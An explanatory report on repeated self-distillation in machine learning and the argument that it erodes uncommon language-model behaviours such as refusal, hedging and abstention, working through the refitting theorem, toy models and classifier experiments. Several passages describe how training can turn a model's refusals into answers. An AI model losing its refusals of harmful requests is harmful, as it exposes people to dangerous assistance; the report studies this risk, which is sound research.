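# Repeated self-distillation and the loss of rare behaviours in language models

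## What self-distillation is and why rare behaviours might be at risk

Self-distillation is a way of training a machine-learning model on its own predictions or outputs. It descends from knowledge distillation, in which a small neural network (the student) learns to copy the predictions of a larger one (the teacher). In self-distillation the two have the same architecture, and the teacher is often an earlier version of the student. The student often does better than the teacher, even though it receives no new information about the task. In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018), image classifiers retrained this way beat their teachers. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) raised one language model's score on a programming benchmark from 42.4% to 55.3%. The method is cheap because it needs neither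 human-written answers nor a stronger model to copy.

A student can also serve as the teacher of the next student, which then inherits any distortions from the earlier pass. Some mathematical results and experiments suggest that repeating this process favours whatever a model already does strongly or often. Several of the behaviours that make language models safe to use seem uncommon, such as refusing a dangerous request, expressing doubt and admitting ignorance. If repeated self-distillation removes uncommon behaviours, these might disappear while the model still scores well at mathematics and code. This argument, called the rarity argument below, is hard to make precise because both "self-distillation" and "rare" have several meanings.

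### Teacher, student and round

Suppose a model is asked for the date of an obscure treaty. It answers 1848 in 70% of cases and 1849 in 25%, and in the other 5% it says it does not know. This model is the teacher, and a second model, the student, trains on its responses. A perfect copy would give each answer equally often, but training is never that exact, and the student might end up at 74%, 23% and 3%. One such pass is called a round. If the student then becomes the next teacher, the second round starts with "I don't know" at 3% instead of 5%.

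The numbers are invented. Whether real training causes changes in the same direction, and for which behaviours, depends a good deal on what the student copies.

### Three loops that share a name

Researchers use "self-distillation" for a range of related ideas, as Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) note in a footnote to *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*. At least three procedures matter for language models, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

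The oldest is refitting to soft predictions. A soft prediction is the model's full output, such as a probability for every possible label, whereas an ordinary training label gives only the correct one. Mobahi and colleagues study the loop in its simplest form. They fit a function to data points with a penalty on complexity, replace the original labels with the fitted values at the same points, and fit again. Each fit starts from scratch. Only the fitted values pass from one round to the next, and the true labels are not used after the first fit. Furlanello and colleagues also start every student afresh, from a new random seed, but their basic procedure is gentler because it trains each student on the correct labels as well as the previous generation's output distribution.

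In the second procedure, fine-tuning on sampled answers, the model writes text and then trains on it as if a human had written it. Zhang and colleagues sampled one answer from the frozen model for each of about 10,000 programming problems, then applied standard next-token training without checking whether the answers were correct. They also truncated the sampling, which kept the least likely continuations out of the training text. The student trains only on the sampled text, so a response that the teacher would give one time in twenty may or may not appear in what it learns from.

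Zhang and colleagues describe a single round. When the loop is repeated, each round can either retrain the original model on the newest batch of text or continue training from the previous round's weights. *AdaSTaR* (2025), a paper on models that learn from their own correct solutions, calls these options "resetting" and "accumulating". In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) reset in their main experiments, so only the synthetic dataset passes from one round to the next. They carried the weights over in a variant with preference training, where the model learns to favour one response over another. The choice matters for any claim about gradual loss because small losses can add up when weights carry over. A student that starts from the original model begins with all of that model's refusals and hedges, and can lose only what the new text overwrites.

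In context-conditioned self-distillation, the third procedure, the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher receives the prompt with some extra text, such as a worked solution, an error message or an instruction. The student receives only the prompt, and training pushes its predictions towards those it would have made with the extra text. Teacher and student can share every weight, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) points out that the extra text is then the only source of the training signal. Even when both methods use the same worked solution, this differs from ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the student to imitate the solution itself rather than the change it causes in the student's predictions.

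There are two versions, which differ in who writes the text on which training takes place. Write $x$ for the prompt, $c$ for the extra text, $y$ for a response made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and equals zero when they agree. A bar marks a quantity that training holds constant during the update; without it, the teacher could close the gap by learning to ignore $c$. The losses, as Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, set them out, are

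$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \bar{\pi}_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \bar{\pi}_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar{\pi}_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

In the on-policy loss, the student writes the response from the prompt alone, and the teacher, which is also given $c$, supplies a distribution for each next token. In the off-policy loss, the teacher writes the response given $c$, and the student learns to reproduce it without $c$.

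The two formulas also put student and teacher in opposite order inside the KL term, which matters for minority behaviours. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that putting the teacher first makes the loss give weight to every alternative the teacher supports, while putting the student first penalises the student for placing probability where the teacher places little. This order can be chosen independently of which model writes the training text. For example, *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* trains on the student's own responses with the teacher first.

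In this loop the student's weights normally carry over from step to step, but the choice of teacher varies. Song and Zheng list teachers frozen at the starting model, teachers that follow the student as a moving average, and teachers that periodically copy it. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen teacher in its main on-policy experiments, while *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) uses a moving average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues update on one prompt and one response at a time, and the updated student immediately becomes the next teacher, so a round can be as short as a single training step. Unlike a frozen teacher, which gives the student a fixed target, a moving teacher lets one small shift contribute to the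 next.

### Refusing, hedging and abstaining

A model that declines to explain how to build a biological weapon is refusing. It may well be able to answer, but it withholds the answer because giving it would be unsafe. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, distinguish this from abstention, where the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. The request is harmless, but the model can't work out the dose without the weight. Kirichenko and colleagues also list questions that rest on a false premise and questions to which nobody has the answer, among other occasions for abstention.

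A model hedges when it gives an answer but signals that it is not fully committed to it, as when it says that "probably about a million" people lived in Rome under Augustus. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) recounts that linguists define hedges in much this way, with "I think" and "probably" as stock examples. Hedges also occur in the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Kim and colleagues measure them there by counting ten words, including "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "maybe". This measure is crude because the list also includes "check" and "actually", which need not express doubt. Not every hedge is worth preserving, because models' expressions of doubt often fail to match how certain they are.

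Hedging and abstention are harder to tell apart in practice than in the examples. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as abstention if it avoids a direct answer, even by voicing uncertainty or adding caveats, which comes close to hedging. Lim and colleagues found responses that reject a question's premise but still name a concrete value, and had their automated judge record abstention and attempted answer separately. This report calls a response a hedge if it gives an answer but expresses doubt about it, and an abstention if it gives no answer because the model lacks the knowledge.

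### What "rare" can mean

A behaviour may be rare across prompts because few prompts call for it, or improbable on a given prompt because the model usually does something else there. It may also correspond to a weak component, in the sense used in the mathematics of refitting. There, a fitted function splits into independent patterns (eigenvectors), each with a number (its eigenvalue) that measures its strength. Mobahi and colleagues proved that repeated refitting shrinks the function towards a few of the strongest patterns.

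Refusal is rare across prompts but can be close to certain on the prompts that call for it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 2.3%, 2.7% and 4.3% for three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The collection leaves out prompts flagged as toxic, so the rate in raw traffic may be higher. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase their refusals, the models did not comply with 95% of requests about violent crimes and 92% of those about sex-related crimes. Non-compliance fell to 47% for requests for specialised advice, where it is less clear that a model should refuse. The two main models that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained initially refused or answered safely on all 20 of their harmful training prompts.

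Suppose a teacher model with a refusal rate of 2.3% writes one response to each of 10,000 ordinary prompts. About 230 of the responses will be refusals, most of them to prompts that the model refuses every time, and all of them will be in the student's training data. If the prompts were all programming problems, the data would contain almost no refusals because of the choice of prompts, even though the teacher's tendency to refuse had not changed.

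Abstention, by contrast, can be improbable even on questions that call for it. On such questions, the models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested in 2025 abstained almost always on one dataset and almost never on another. Hedging may not be rare. Before any self-distillation, one small reasoning model wrote about 180 doubt words, as Kim and colleagues define them, per response on hard mathematics problems. Counting responses cannot show whether any of the three behaviours is a weak component.

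### The argument and its conclusion

Set out in steps, the rarity argument runs as follows.

1. Repeated rounds of self-distillation remove the weak components of what a model has learned, or the outputs that are rare.
2. Refusal, hedging and abstention are weak or rare in that same sense.
3. So these behaviours go first.

The opening premise has some support in each of the three loops. For refitting, the support is the theorem about components. For fine-tuning on samples, it is that a finite sample can miss an improbable response. For context-conditioning, Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that likely solutions become likelier over repeated updates while less common correct ones fade. This support covers weak components and responses that are improbable on a given prompt, but not behaviours that are rare only across prompts. Yet rarity across prompts is what makes the second premise seem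 obvious, at least for refusal. The argument that repeated refitting will erase refusal because models refuse, say, 3% of requests therefore confuses two meanings of "rare".

A behaviour can also decline for reasons unrelated to its rarity. When the teacher receives a worked solution, it writes far fewer words like "perhaps", and a student that learns to match it will write fewer of them too, however common they were. This is an example of directional pressure, a systematic push from the training targets towards or away from a behaviour.

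The conclusion needs a definition before anyone can test it. Let $r_b(t)$ be the rate at which a model shows behaviour $b$ after round $t$, measured on prompts that call for it, or its score if $b$ is an ability such as arithmetic. The proportional loss is

$$L_b(t) = 1 - \frac{r_b(t)}{r_b(0)}$$

and a safety behaviour goes first if its $L$ exceeds that of the model's other abilities at the same round. If abstention falls from 10% to 5% while a mathematics score falls from 80% to 70%, mathematics has lost more points, but abstention has lost half of what there was and mathematics an eighth. Abstention went first. (For multiple-choice tests the score should be the margin above guessing, since a model that has lost everything still gets a quarter of four-option questions right.)

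The comparison has to come before degeneration, the late stage at which some loops produce repetitive or unreadable text and lose every ability at once. Abdel Sadek and colleagues excluded models with more than 5% degenerate outputs. In the remaining models, refusals fell while performance on mathematics and instruction-following held up. This matches the conclusion of the rarity argument but doesn't confirm its premises, because directional pressure could produce the same pattern. Distinguishing the two explanations requires either comparing refusals with a harmless behaviour that was just as rare, or repeating the training with different extra text for the teacher.

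## How repeated refitting shrinks a function to its strongest components

The first premise of the rarity argument rests on a theorem about regression (fitting a curve to data points), not language models. Mobahi and colleagues show that each refit multiplies every component of the function by a number below one, and that this number is smaller for weaker components. The weaker components therefore shrink faster, and the strongest make up a growing share of what remains. In their setting, the whole function eventually shrinks to zero.

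### Fitting a curve within an error tolerance

Suppose there are $K$ data points, each with an input $x_k$ and a label $y_k$ that gives the height of the curve there. Infinitely many curves pass close to all the points. Mobahi and colleagues choose among them by setting a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for the mean squared error. Of all the functions within the tolerance, they take the one with the smallest penalty $R(f)$:

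$$\min_f R(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f(x_k)-y_k\big)^2 \le \varepsilon$$

The penalty is zero for the function that equals zero everywhere and positive for any other. In the paper's toy example, it measures how sharply the curve bends, so the procedure returns the smoothest curve that fits the points within a set tolerance. Textbook regression usually gives the penalty a fixed weight instead. Setting a tolerance is closer to how people train large networks, which can often fit their data to any accuracy, so people choose when to stop training.

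The same function also minimises a plain sum, the error plus $c$ times the penalty, provided $c$ has the value at which the error comes to exactly $\varepsilon$. For a given $c$ the solution has a closed form:

$$f(x) = \mathbf{g}_x^{\top}\,(c\,\mathbf{I}+\mathbf{G})^{-1}\,\mathbf{y}$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ is the list of labels. The kernel matrix $\mathbf{G}$ has one entry for each pair of data points, measuring how closely the penalty ties together the curve's heights at those two points. The vector $\mathbf{g}_x$ holds the same measurements between a new input $x$ and each data point.

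The eigenvectors of $\mathbf{G}$ are $K$ patterns of values across the data points, and any list of labels is a sum of these patterns in amounts $z_1, \dots, z_K$. Each pattern has an eigenvalue $d_k > 0$, and these are the components and strengths of the theorem. Fitting acts on each component separately. If the labels contain an amount $z_k$ of component $k$, the fitted values contain

$$\frac{d_k}{c+d_k}\,z_k$$

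A component whose eigenvalue is much larger than $c$ stays almost intact, and one whose eigenvalue is much smaller mostly disappears. The eigenvalues depend only on the inputs and the penalty, not on the labels.

In the toy example, where the data points are evenly spaced and the penalty measures bending, the components are sine waves, and the smoother ones are stronger. Their eigenvalues fall roughly with the fourth power of the number of half-waves, so a full wave's eigenvalue is about one-sixteenth that of a single arch.

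### What each refit does

Each round refits the curve to its own fitted values with the same inputs, penalty and tolerance, so the matrix $\mathbf{G}$ and the components stay the same. Only their amounts and the value of $c$ change. If $z_{k,t}$ is the amount of component $k$ in the labels for fit $t$, with $t=0$ for the original training, then

$$z_{k,t+1} = \frac{d_k}{c_t+d_k}\,z_{k,t}$$

The constant $c_t$ carries a subscript because the labels shrink while the tolerance does not. An error that was small beside the original labels is large beside labels half their size. A heavier penalty then still meets the tolerance, so $c_t$ rises from one fit to the next. Mobahi and colleagues have no formula for its exact value, which depends on all the earlier shrinkage, but they bound it on both sides:

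$$\frac{d_{\min}\sqrt{K\varepsilon}}{\lVert \mathbf{z}_t\rVert-\sqrt{K\varepsilon}} \;\le\; c_t \;\le\; \frac{d_{\max}\sqrt{K\varepsilon}}{\lVert \mathbf{z}_t\rVert-\sqrt{K\varepsilon}}$$

where $\lVert \mathbf{z}_t\rVert$ is the overall size of the current labels, and $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. Both bounds go to infinity as the labels shrink towards the size $\sqrt{K\varepsilon}$.

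Now compare a strong component $k$ with a weak component $j$. Each fit multiplies the ratio of what remains of $k$ to what remains of $j$ by

$$\frac{1+c_t/d_j}{1+c_t/d_k}$$

which is greater than one whenever $d_k > d_j$. The ratio therefore grows with every fit, and because $c_t$ rises, it grows by a larger factor each time. Mobahi and colleagues call this sparsification, in a relative sense: the weak components never reach zero while the function survives, but they become negligible beside the strong ones.

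### An example with three components

With eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and $c$ held at 0.1, each fit multiplies the corresponding components by 0.909, 0.5 and 0.091. After five fits (the original training and four rounds of self-distillation), about 0.62 of the strongest component remains, 0.03 of the middle one and 0.000006 of the weakest.

Holding $c$ constant is a simplification that affects the result. Suppose the original labels contain one unit of each component. A tolerance loose enough to make the first $c$ equal 0.1 would give the zero function at the first refit. With a tighter tolerance of 0.086, which is 8.6% of the labels' mean square, the recurrence gives the following values.

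| Fit | $c_t$ | Left of $d=1$ | Left of $d=0.1$ | Left of $d=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original training) | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.087 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.000015 |
| 4 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The components are lost in the same order as before, but at a very different pace. The first refit removes about 5% of what was left of the strongest component, and the third removes about two thirds of what was left by then. After one refit, the function has kept its main shape but lost most of its finest detail.

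A single fit with a heavier penalty can't imitate this, because however large $c$ is, one fit can favour the strongest component over the weakest by at most the ratio of their eigenvalues, which is 100 here. By fit 3 in the table, repeated fitting favours it by a factor of more than 16,000. Mobahi and colleagues use this point to distinguish self-distillation from early stopping, meaning ending training at a larger error. Both prevent the model from fitting its data too closely, but only self-distillation keeps concentrating the function in fewer components.

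### Collapse to zero

The zero function's error is the mean square of the labels. Once the labels have shrunk enough that this error is at most $\varepsilon$, the zero function lies within the tolerance. It also has the smallest possible penalty, so it is the solution, and every later refit returns it again. This happens at fit 4 in the table. Mobahi and colleagues proved that it must happen eventually, because every refit shrinks the labels.

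The collapse need not happen at any definite round if the penalty has a fixed weight. Borup and Andersen (2021) analysed that version in *Even Your Teacher Needs Guidance*. There $c$ is constant, so the calculation with factors of 0.909, 0.5 and 0.091 is exact. The ratio between two components grows by the same factor at every fit, and the function approaches zero without reaching it. Both versions lose the weak components first, but only the fixed tolerance causes sudden collapse.

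For the version with a tolerance, Mobahi and colleagues give a number of rounds that are certain to be possible before collapse:

$$\underline{t} = \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{\lVert \mathbf{y}_0\rVert}{\sqrt{K\varepsilon}}-1\right), \qquad \kappa = \frac{d_{\max}}{d_{\min}}$$

where $\mathbf{y}_0$ is the list of original labels. Large labels and a small tolerance raise the number, and a wide spread of eigenvalues lowers it. The guarantee is cautious. For the three-component example it comes to 0.02 of a round, although three refits take place before the function collapses. To guarantee ten rounds with the same eigenvalues, the tolerance would have to be about a millionth of the labels' mean square.

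A smaller tolerance also gives a sparser solution in the end, which seems odd at first, since a tighter fit removes less at each round. The explanation is that more rounds then fit in before collapse, and many small steps discriminate between components better than one large step. Suppose the strongest of the three components is to fall to 0.9. A single fit that does this leaves about 8% of the weakest. A long series of very small steps that does the same leaves about 0.003%. (If the tolerance is exactly zero, the fit reproduces its labels and nothing ever changes.)

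Mobahi and colleagues prove the result for a lower bound on the ratio between neighbouring components at the last guaranteed round. With eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, that bound rises only to 1.0009 as the tolerance goes to zero. The theorem therefore shows the direction of the effect, but its guarantees are far too weak to predict how much of a given component will be left after, say, five rounds, which requires running the recurrence.

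### Why a few rounds can help

Labels usually contain noise. Random noise of equal size at every data point spreads evenly over the components, but a smooth true function lies mostly in the strong ones, so the weak ones contain little except noise. Shrinking the weak components then removes more error than it adds. Later rounds start to shrink components that contain the true function, and the fit gets worse.

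Mobahi and colleagues' toy example follows this pattern. They took 11 points from one full sine wave, with heights between −1 and 1, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A fit without a penalty reproduced the noise. With a tolerance of 0.04 (0.045 in the published code), self-distillation first brought the curve closer to the true wave and then flattened it too much. The function collapsed after four fits, counting the original. The weights of the 11 components shrank in the predicted order.

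How much of each component ought to survive has a simple answer, which Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) derive in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*. If the true function contributes an amount $a$ to a component and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the best factor for that component is

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+\sigma^2}$$

This formula does not include the eigenvalue. In the toy example, the true function is a full wave, which is the second-strongest component. The best fit would keep about 95% of the full wave and none of the other ten components. Refitting cannot produce that fit, because each round removes a larger share of the full wave than of the single arch, which is the strongest component but is absent from the true function. Refitting works well only to the extent that the strong components are the true ones. It removes a weak component that carries real information just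 as it would remove noise.

Mobahi and colleagues also found that a chain of refits gives the same function as a single fit with a different kernel, whose eigenvalues fall with every round. As they fall, standard bounds on how much worse the function can perform on new data than on the training data tighten. Each round therefore fits the training data less closely but makes performance on that data a more dependable guide to performance on new data, and it helps as long as the second effect is larger.

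### Experiments with neural networks

Mobahi and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave the same way by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These are standard collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, each with 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures. Most of the experiments used ResNet-50, a common network design. Each chain ran for more than ten rounds, whereas earlier studies had stopped after one or two. Every student started from new random weights, and the researchers repeated each chain ten times.

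Accuracy on the test pictures rose in the first rounds and then declined, while accuracy on the original training labels fell as the rounds went on. The paper shows these results as curves and gives no numbers for the size of the gain or the loss. The pattern held on both datasets, for a second network design (VGG-16) on CIFAR-100, and with the cross-entropy loss normally used for classifiers, which the theorem does not cover. The authors also trained fresh networks on the true labels and stopped them at the training losses that the self-distilled networks had reached. Test accuracy differed between the two groups, as one would expect if early stopping and self-distillation work differently.

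Borup and Andersen later fitted ResNet-50 to CIFAR-10 five times in succession, with four random seeds. Accuracy generally dropped from one fit to the next when the true labels had little or no weight in training, but not when they had more.

There is some theoretical reason to expect this match, because a very wide network trained with squared error behaves almost like kernel regression with a fixed kernel, so the theorem should hold for it approximately. But real networks are narrower, and their internal features change during training. The experiments also measured accuracy rather than components. One result fits the theory less well. Self-distillation still improved performance when the authors replaced the teacher's soft predictions with its single most likely class for each picture. Very few of these labels differ from the original ones, because the teacher already classifies almost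 all its training pictures correctly. The authors called the result surprising and suggested a link with learning from noisy labels.

### When further rounds do not hurt

Mobahi and colleagues explain the brief gain followed by decline under the assumption that the student is never trained on the true labels again. Later theoretical work without that assumption leads to a different conclusion about the effect of repetition.

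*Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) studies a single round of self-distillation in linear regression with a penalty of fixed weight $\lambda$. The student trains on a mixture, with weight $\xi$ on the teacher's predictions and $1-\xi$ on the true labels. Pure refitting is the case $\xi=1$, where the difference between the refit and the original fit is exactly $\lambda$ times the rate at which the original fit changes as $\lambda$ grows. A refit therefore moves the function in the same direction as a slightly heavier penalty would. This helps if the original penalty was too light, but if it was already too heavy, pure refitting can make the student worse than its teacher from the first round.

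The best weight follows from the same fact:

$$\xi^{*} = -\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\frac{R'(\lambda)}{D(\lambda)}$$

In this formula $R(\lambda)$ is the teacher's error on new data, $R'$ is its slope, and $D$ is the mean squared difference between the predictions of the original fit and the pure refit. The best weight is positive if a heavier penalty would reduce the error and negative if it would increase it. A negative weight moves the student away from its teacher's predictions, which restores some of what the penalty had removed from the weak components. Dang and colleagues proved that a student with the best weight always has a lower error than its teacher, except where the slope is zero, as it is at the teacher's best possible penalty. They also describe a scheme with many rounds in which the error never rises if each round uses its own best weight.

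Pareek and colleagues allow a separate weight at each round and choose all the weights together. They find that extra rounds never hurt, since a longer chain can always reproduce a shorter one. For a specially constructed family of problems with $r$ independent input directions, they prove that $r$ rounds bring the excess error (the part not due to unavoidable noise) down to at most $\gamma^2/n$, where $\gamma^2$ is the noise variance and $n$ the number of data points. Without self-distillation, even the best penalty leaves at least $0.98\,r\gamma^2/n$. The proven advantage over a single round is much smaller, because the lower bound for one round is only about $r\gamma^2/(517n)$. The theorem therefore guarantees an advantage over one round only when $r$ exceeds 517.

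The gain requires that the input directions differ in strength and that the true function be concentrated in a few of them. If all directions are equally strong, or the true function spreads evenly over them, ordinary regression with a well-chosen penalty does as well as any number of rounds of self-distillation. On a real dataset of air-quality measurements, the test error was 2.01 for ordinary regression, 1.99 after one round and 1.06 after two. On another real dataset, of household energy use, self-distillation brought no improvement.

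Weak components are lost first because each round trains on the teacher's predictions alone, and repetition by itself would not cause this. If the weights can be chosen freely and no two directions are equally strong, $r$ rounds can give every component its best factor, whatever its eigenvalue. Even if the true function lies entirely in one of the weakest components, the procedure will keep that component and suppress the stronger ones. The weights this requires can be extreme, though. In the air-quality test they were −0.9 and −16.2, far outside the usual range from 0 to 1, and finding them took a separate set of true labels. A language model that trains only on its own outputs has neither such weights nor true labels, so pure refitting remains the closer comparison.

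It is less certain whether shrinkage explains the gains in neural networks at all. In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) report examples that contradict existing theoretical explanations of distillation. They attribute the better performance to flatter minima, weight settings where small changes barely affect the loss. If they are right, the early rise in test accuracy is poor evidence that weak components are shrinking. The steady fall in accuracy on the original training labels is better evidence, although any long chain of imperfect copies would drift from those labels.

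## Whether a rare behaviour is a weak component

The refitting theorem ranks components by eigenvalue, and the rarity argument ranks behaviours by how few prompts call for them. The argument's second premise is true only if these rankings agree. They do agree in the simplest model of refusal, but refusal there still survives any number of refits. It disappears only if harmful prompts also resemble ordinary ones.

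### Two groups of prompts

Suppose 95% of the prompts in a training set are ordinary and 5% are harmful. The model scores each prompt, and answers if the score is positive and refuses if it is negative. The original labels are +1 for ordinary prompts and −1 for harmful ones. The kernel, which measures how similar two prompts are, is 1 if they belong to the same group and $s$ otherwise.

All prompts in a group then get the same score, so two numbers describe the whole function, the ordinary score and the refusal score. The kernel matrix (similarities divided by the number of prompts) reduces to two rows and two columns, and a fit with constant $c$ turns the labels $\mathbf{y}$ into the scores $\mathbf{f}$:

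$$\mathbf{f} = \mathbf{M}\,(c\,\mathbf{I}+\mathbf{M})^{-1}\,\mathbf{y}, \qquad \mathbf{M} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05\,s \\ 0.95\,s & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the groups have nothing in common ($s=0$), each group is its own component, and its eigenvalue is its share of the prompts, 0.95 for the ordinary group and 0.05 for the refusal group. In this case, the rarer group is also the weaker component. With $c=0.05$, each fit multiplies the ordinary score by $0.95/1.00 = 0.95$ and the refusal score by $0.05/0.10 = 0.5$. After five fits, the ordinary score is 0.77 and the refusal score is −0.03.

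Refusal has lost 97% of its score, but the model still refuses every harmful prompt because multiplying a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The proportional loss $L$, which counts refusals rather than scores, is therefore still zero. However, a small disturbance could push a score of −0.03 above zero.

### When harmful prompts resemble ordinary ones

If the similarity between groups is 0.5, the eigenvalues change only slightly, to 0.963 and 0.037, but the strong component now covers both groups with the same sign and gives harmful prompts about half the score of ordinary ones. It represents a general tendency to answer. The weak component lies almost entirely on the harmful prompts and makes them an exception to that tendency.

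The refusal label of −1 is therefore the sum of +0.50 from the strong component and −1.50 from the weak one. Each fit with $c=0.05$ multiplies the strong part by 0.951 and the weak part by 0.425.

| | Strong part | Weak part | Refusal score | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.50 | −1.50 | −1 | 1 |
| First fit | 0.47 | −0.64 | −0.16 | 0.93 |
| Second fit | 0.45 | −0.27 | +0.18 | 0.87 |
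| Third fit | 0.43 | −0.12 | +0.31 | 0.83 |

The first fit is the original training, so the second fit is the first round of self-distillation. That single round turns every refusal into an answer, while the ordinary score hardly changes. The result is worse with a fixed error tolerance, as in the theorem. In that case the constant $c$ rises from 0.05 to 0.21 at the second fit, which gives a refusal score of +0.29 and an ordinary score of 0.75.

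Overlap makes a score change sign only when the groups differ in size. If the two groups are equally large and their similarity is still 0.5, the labels lie wholly in the component that has opposite signs in the two groups. Both scores then shrink at the same rate, to +0.69 and −0.69 after two fits, and neither ever changes sign. If one group is larger and the similarity is at all positive, the strongest component has the majority's sign in both groups. With $c$ constant, the minority's score must then eventually cross zero. At a similarity of 0.1, this happens at the fourth fit, when the ordinary score is 0.81.

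Rarity matters in combination with overlap, and overlap mostly determines how soon the behaviour is lost. Overlap is limited in practice, because a model that refuses reliably must have features that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. At a similarity of 0.7, the first fit already gives harmful prompts a positive score, so the original training would have failed to teach refusal at all.

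### Rare behaviours that last and common ones that fade

Without overlap, a group's eigenvalue is its share of the prompts multiplied by the similarity within the group. The example set this similarity to 1 for both groups, but it can differ between them. If harmful prompts produce a large, consistent signal in the model's features, their similarity to one another might be 19. If they make up 5% of the prompts, their eigenvalue would be $0.05 \times 19 = 0.95$. Refusal would be as strong a component as answering and would fade no faster.

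Conversely, a behaviour that many prompts call for can be a weak component if it depends on a fine distinction. For example, the ordinary prompts might fall into two halves with a similarity of 0.98, one calling for a hedge and the other for a plain answer. A second score, with labels +1 and −1 for the two halves, represents this difference. Its eigenvalue is only $0.475 \times (1-0.98) = 0.0095$. After two fits with $c=0.05$, about 2.5% of the hedging score remains, compared with 25% of the refusal score in the example without overlap, even though 47.5% of all prompts call for hedging and only 5% call for refusal. Similarly, the finest wave in the curve-fitting example of Mobahi and colleagues is present at every data point but shrinks fastest.

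Abstention could well be of this kind. The question about a dog's prednisone dose is unanswerable only because it leaves out the dog's weight, so the model's features for it may be much like those for an answerable question. Blatantly harmful requests are probably easier to distinguish from ordinary ones.

Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, reach the same distinction from a different process. They study ordinary training on true targets with weight decay, which multiplies all the weights by $1-d$ at every step, for some small $d$. If each pattern in the data has a parameter to itself, the fraction of it that survives in the long run is

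$$\frac{(1-d)\,\eta\,p}{d+(1-d)\,\eta\,p}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p$ is how often the pattern occurs. If patterns share parameters, as they do in any neural network, the same formula holds for shared directions, with an eigenvalue in place of $p$. Frequency is thus the right measure only when nothing is shared.

Even patterns that occur equally often can be retained at different rates, depending on when they occur in training. Gao and colleagues taught a small network 512 arbitrary associations and gave some of them extra practice, either early or late in training. Each association occurred exactly as often under both schedules. With moderate weight decay, the network retained 23% of the favoured associations when the extra practice came early and 99.5% when it came late. It retained 46.5% of the other associations under the early schedule and none under the late one.

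### Evidence from image classifiers

In image classification, the closest equivalent of a rare behaviour is a class with few training pictures. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) tested whether distillation improves accuracy on every class. They ran one round of self-distillation on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and compared the student with an identical network trained on the true labels alone. The student's average accuracy was 0.4 points higher, but its accuracy on the ten worst classes was 2.6 points lower.

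ImageNet's classes are about equally large, so its worst-performing classes are hard but not rare. To study rarity, Lukasik and colleagues removed pictures from the CIFAR datasets until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. On the reduced CIFAR-100, self-distillation raised average accuracy from 43.2% to 45.4% but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes from 2.3% to 0.9%. This is a proportional loss of more than 60%, though the network barely recognised these classes to begin with. On CIFAR-10, reduced to the same ratio, accuracy on the worst class rose from 60.3% to 64.7%. Lukasik and colleagues conclude that rarity by itself does not predict harm, since a network can learn some classes from a few pictures.

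A better predictor was whether the teacher made confident mistakes. The authors sorted the classes in the thinned CIFAR-100 into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five groups, the teacher on average rated some wrong class above the right one, and the student generally did even worse than the teacher. The authors found a similar pattern outside image recognition when they distilled random forests that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points overall but fell by 2.4 points for Black women and 5.9 points for Asian men.

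These results support the rarity argument less than they seem to. The students got worse mainly where the teacher was already wrong, whereas a safety-trained model usually refuses harmful requests correctly. Borderline requests are a closer parallel, because the teacher is unreliable on them.

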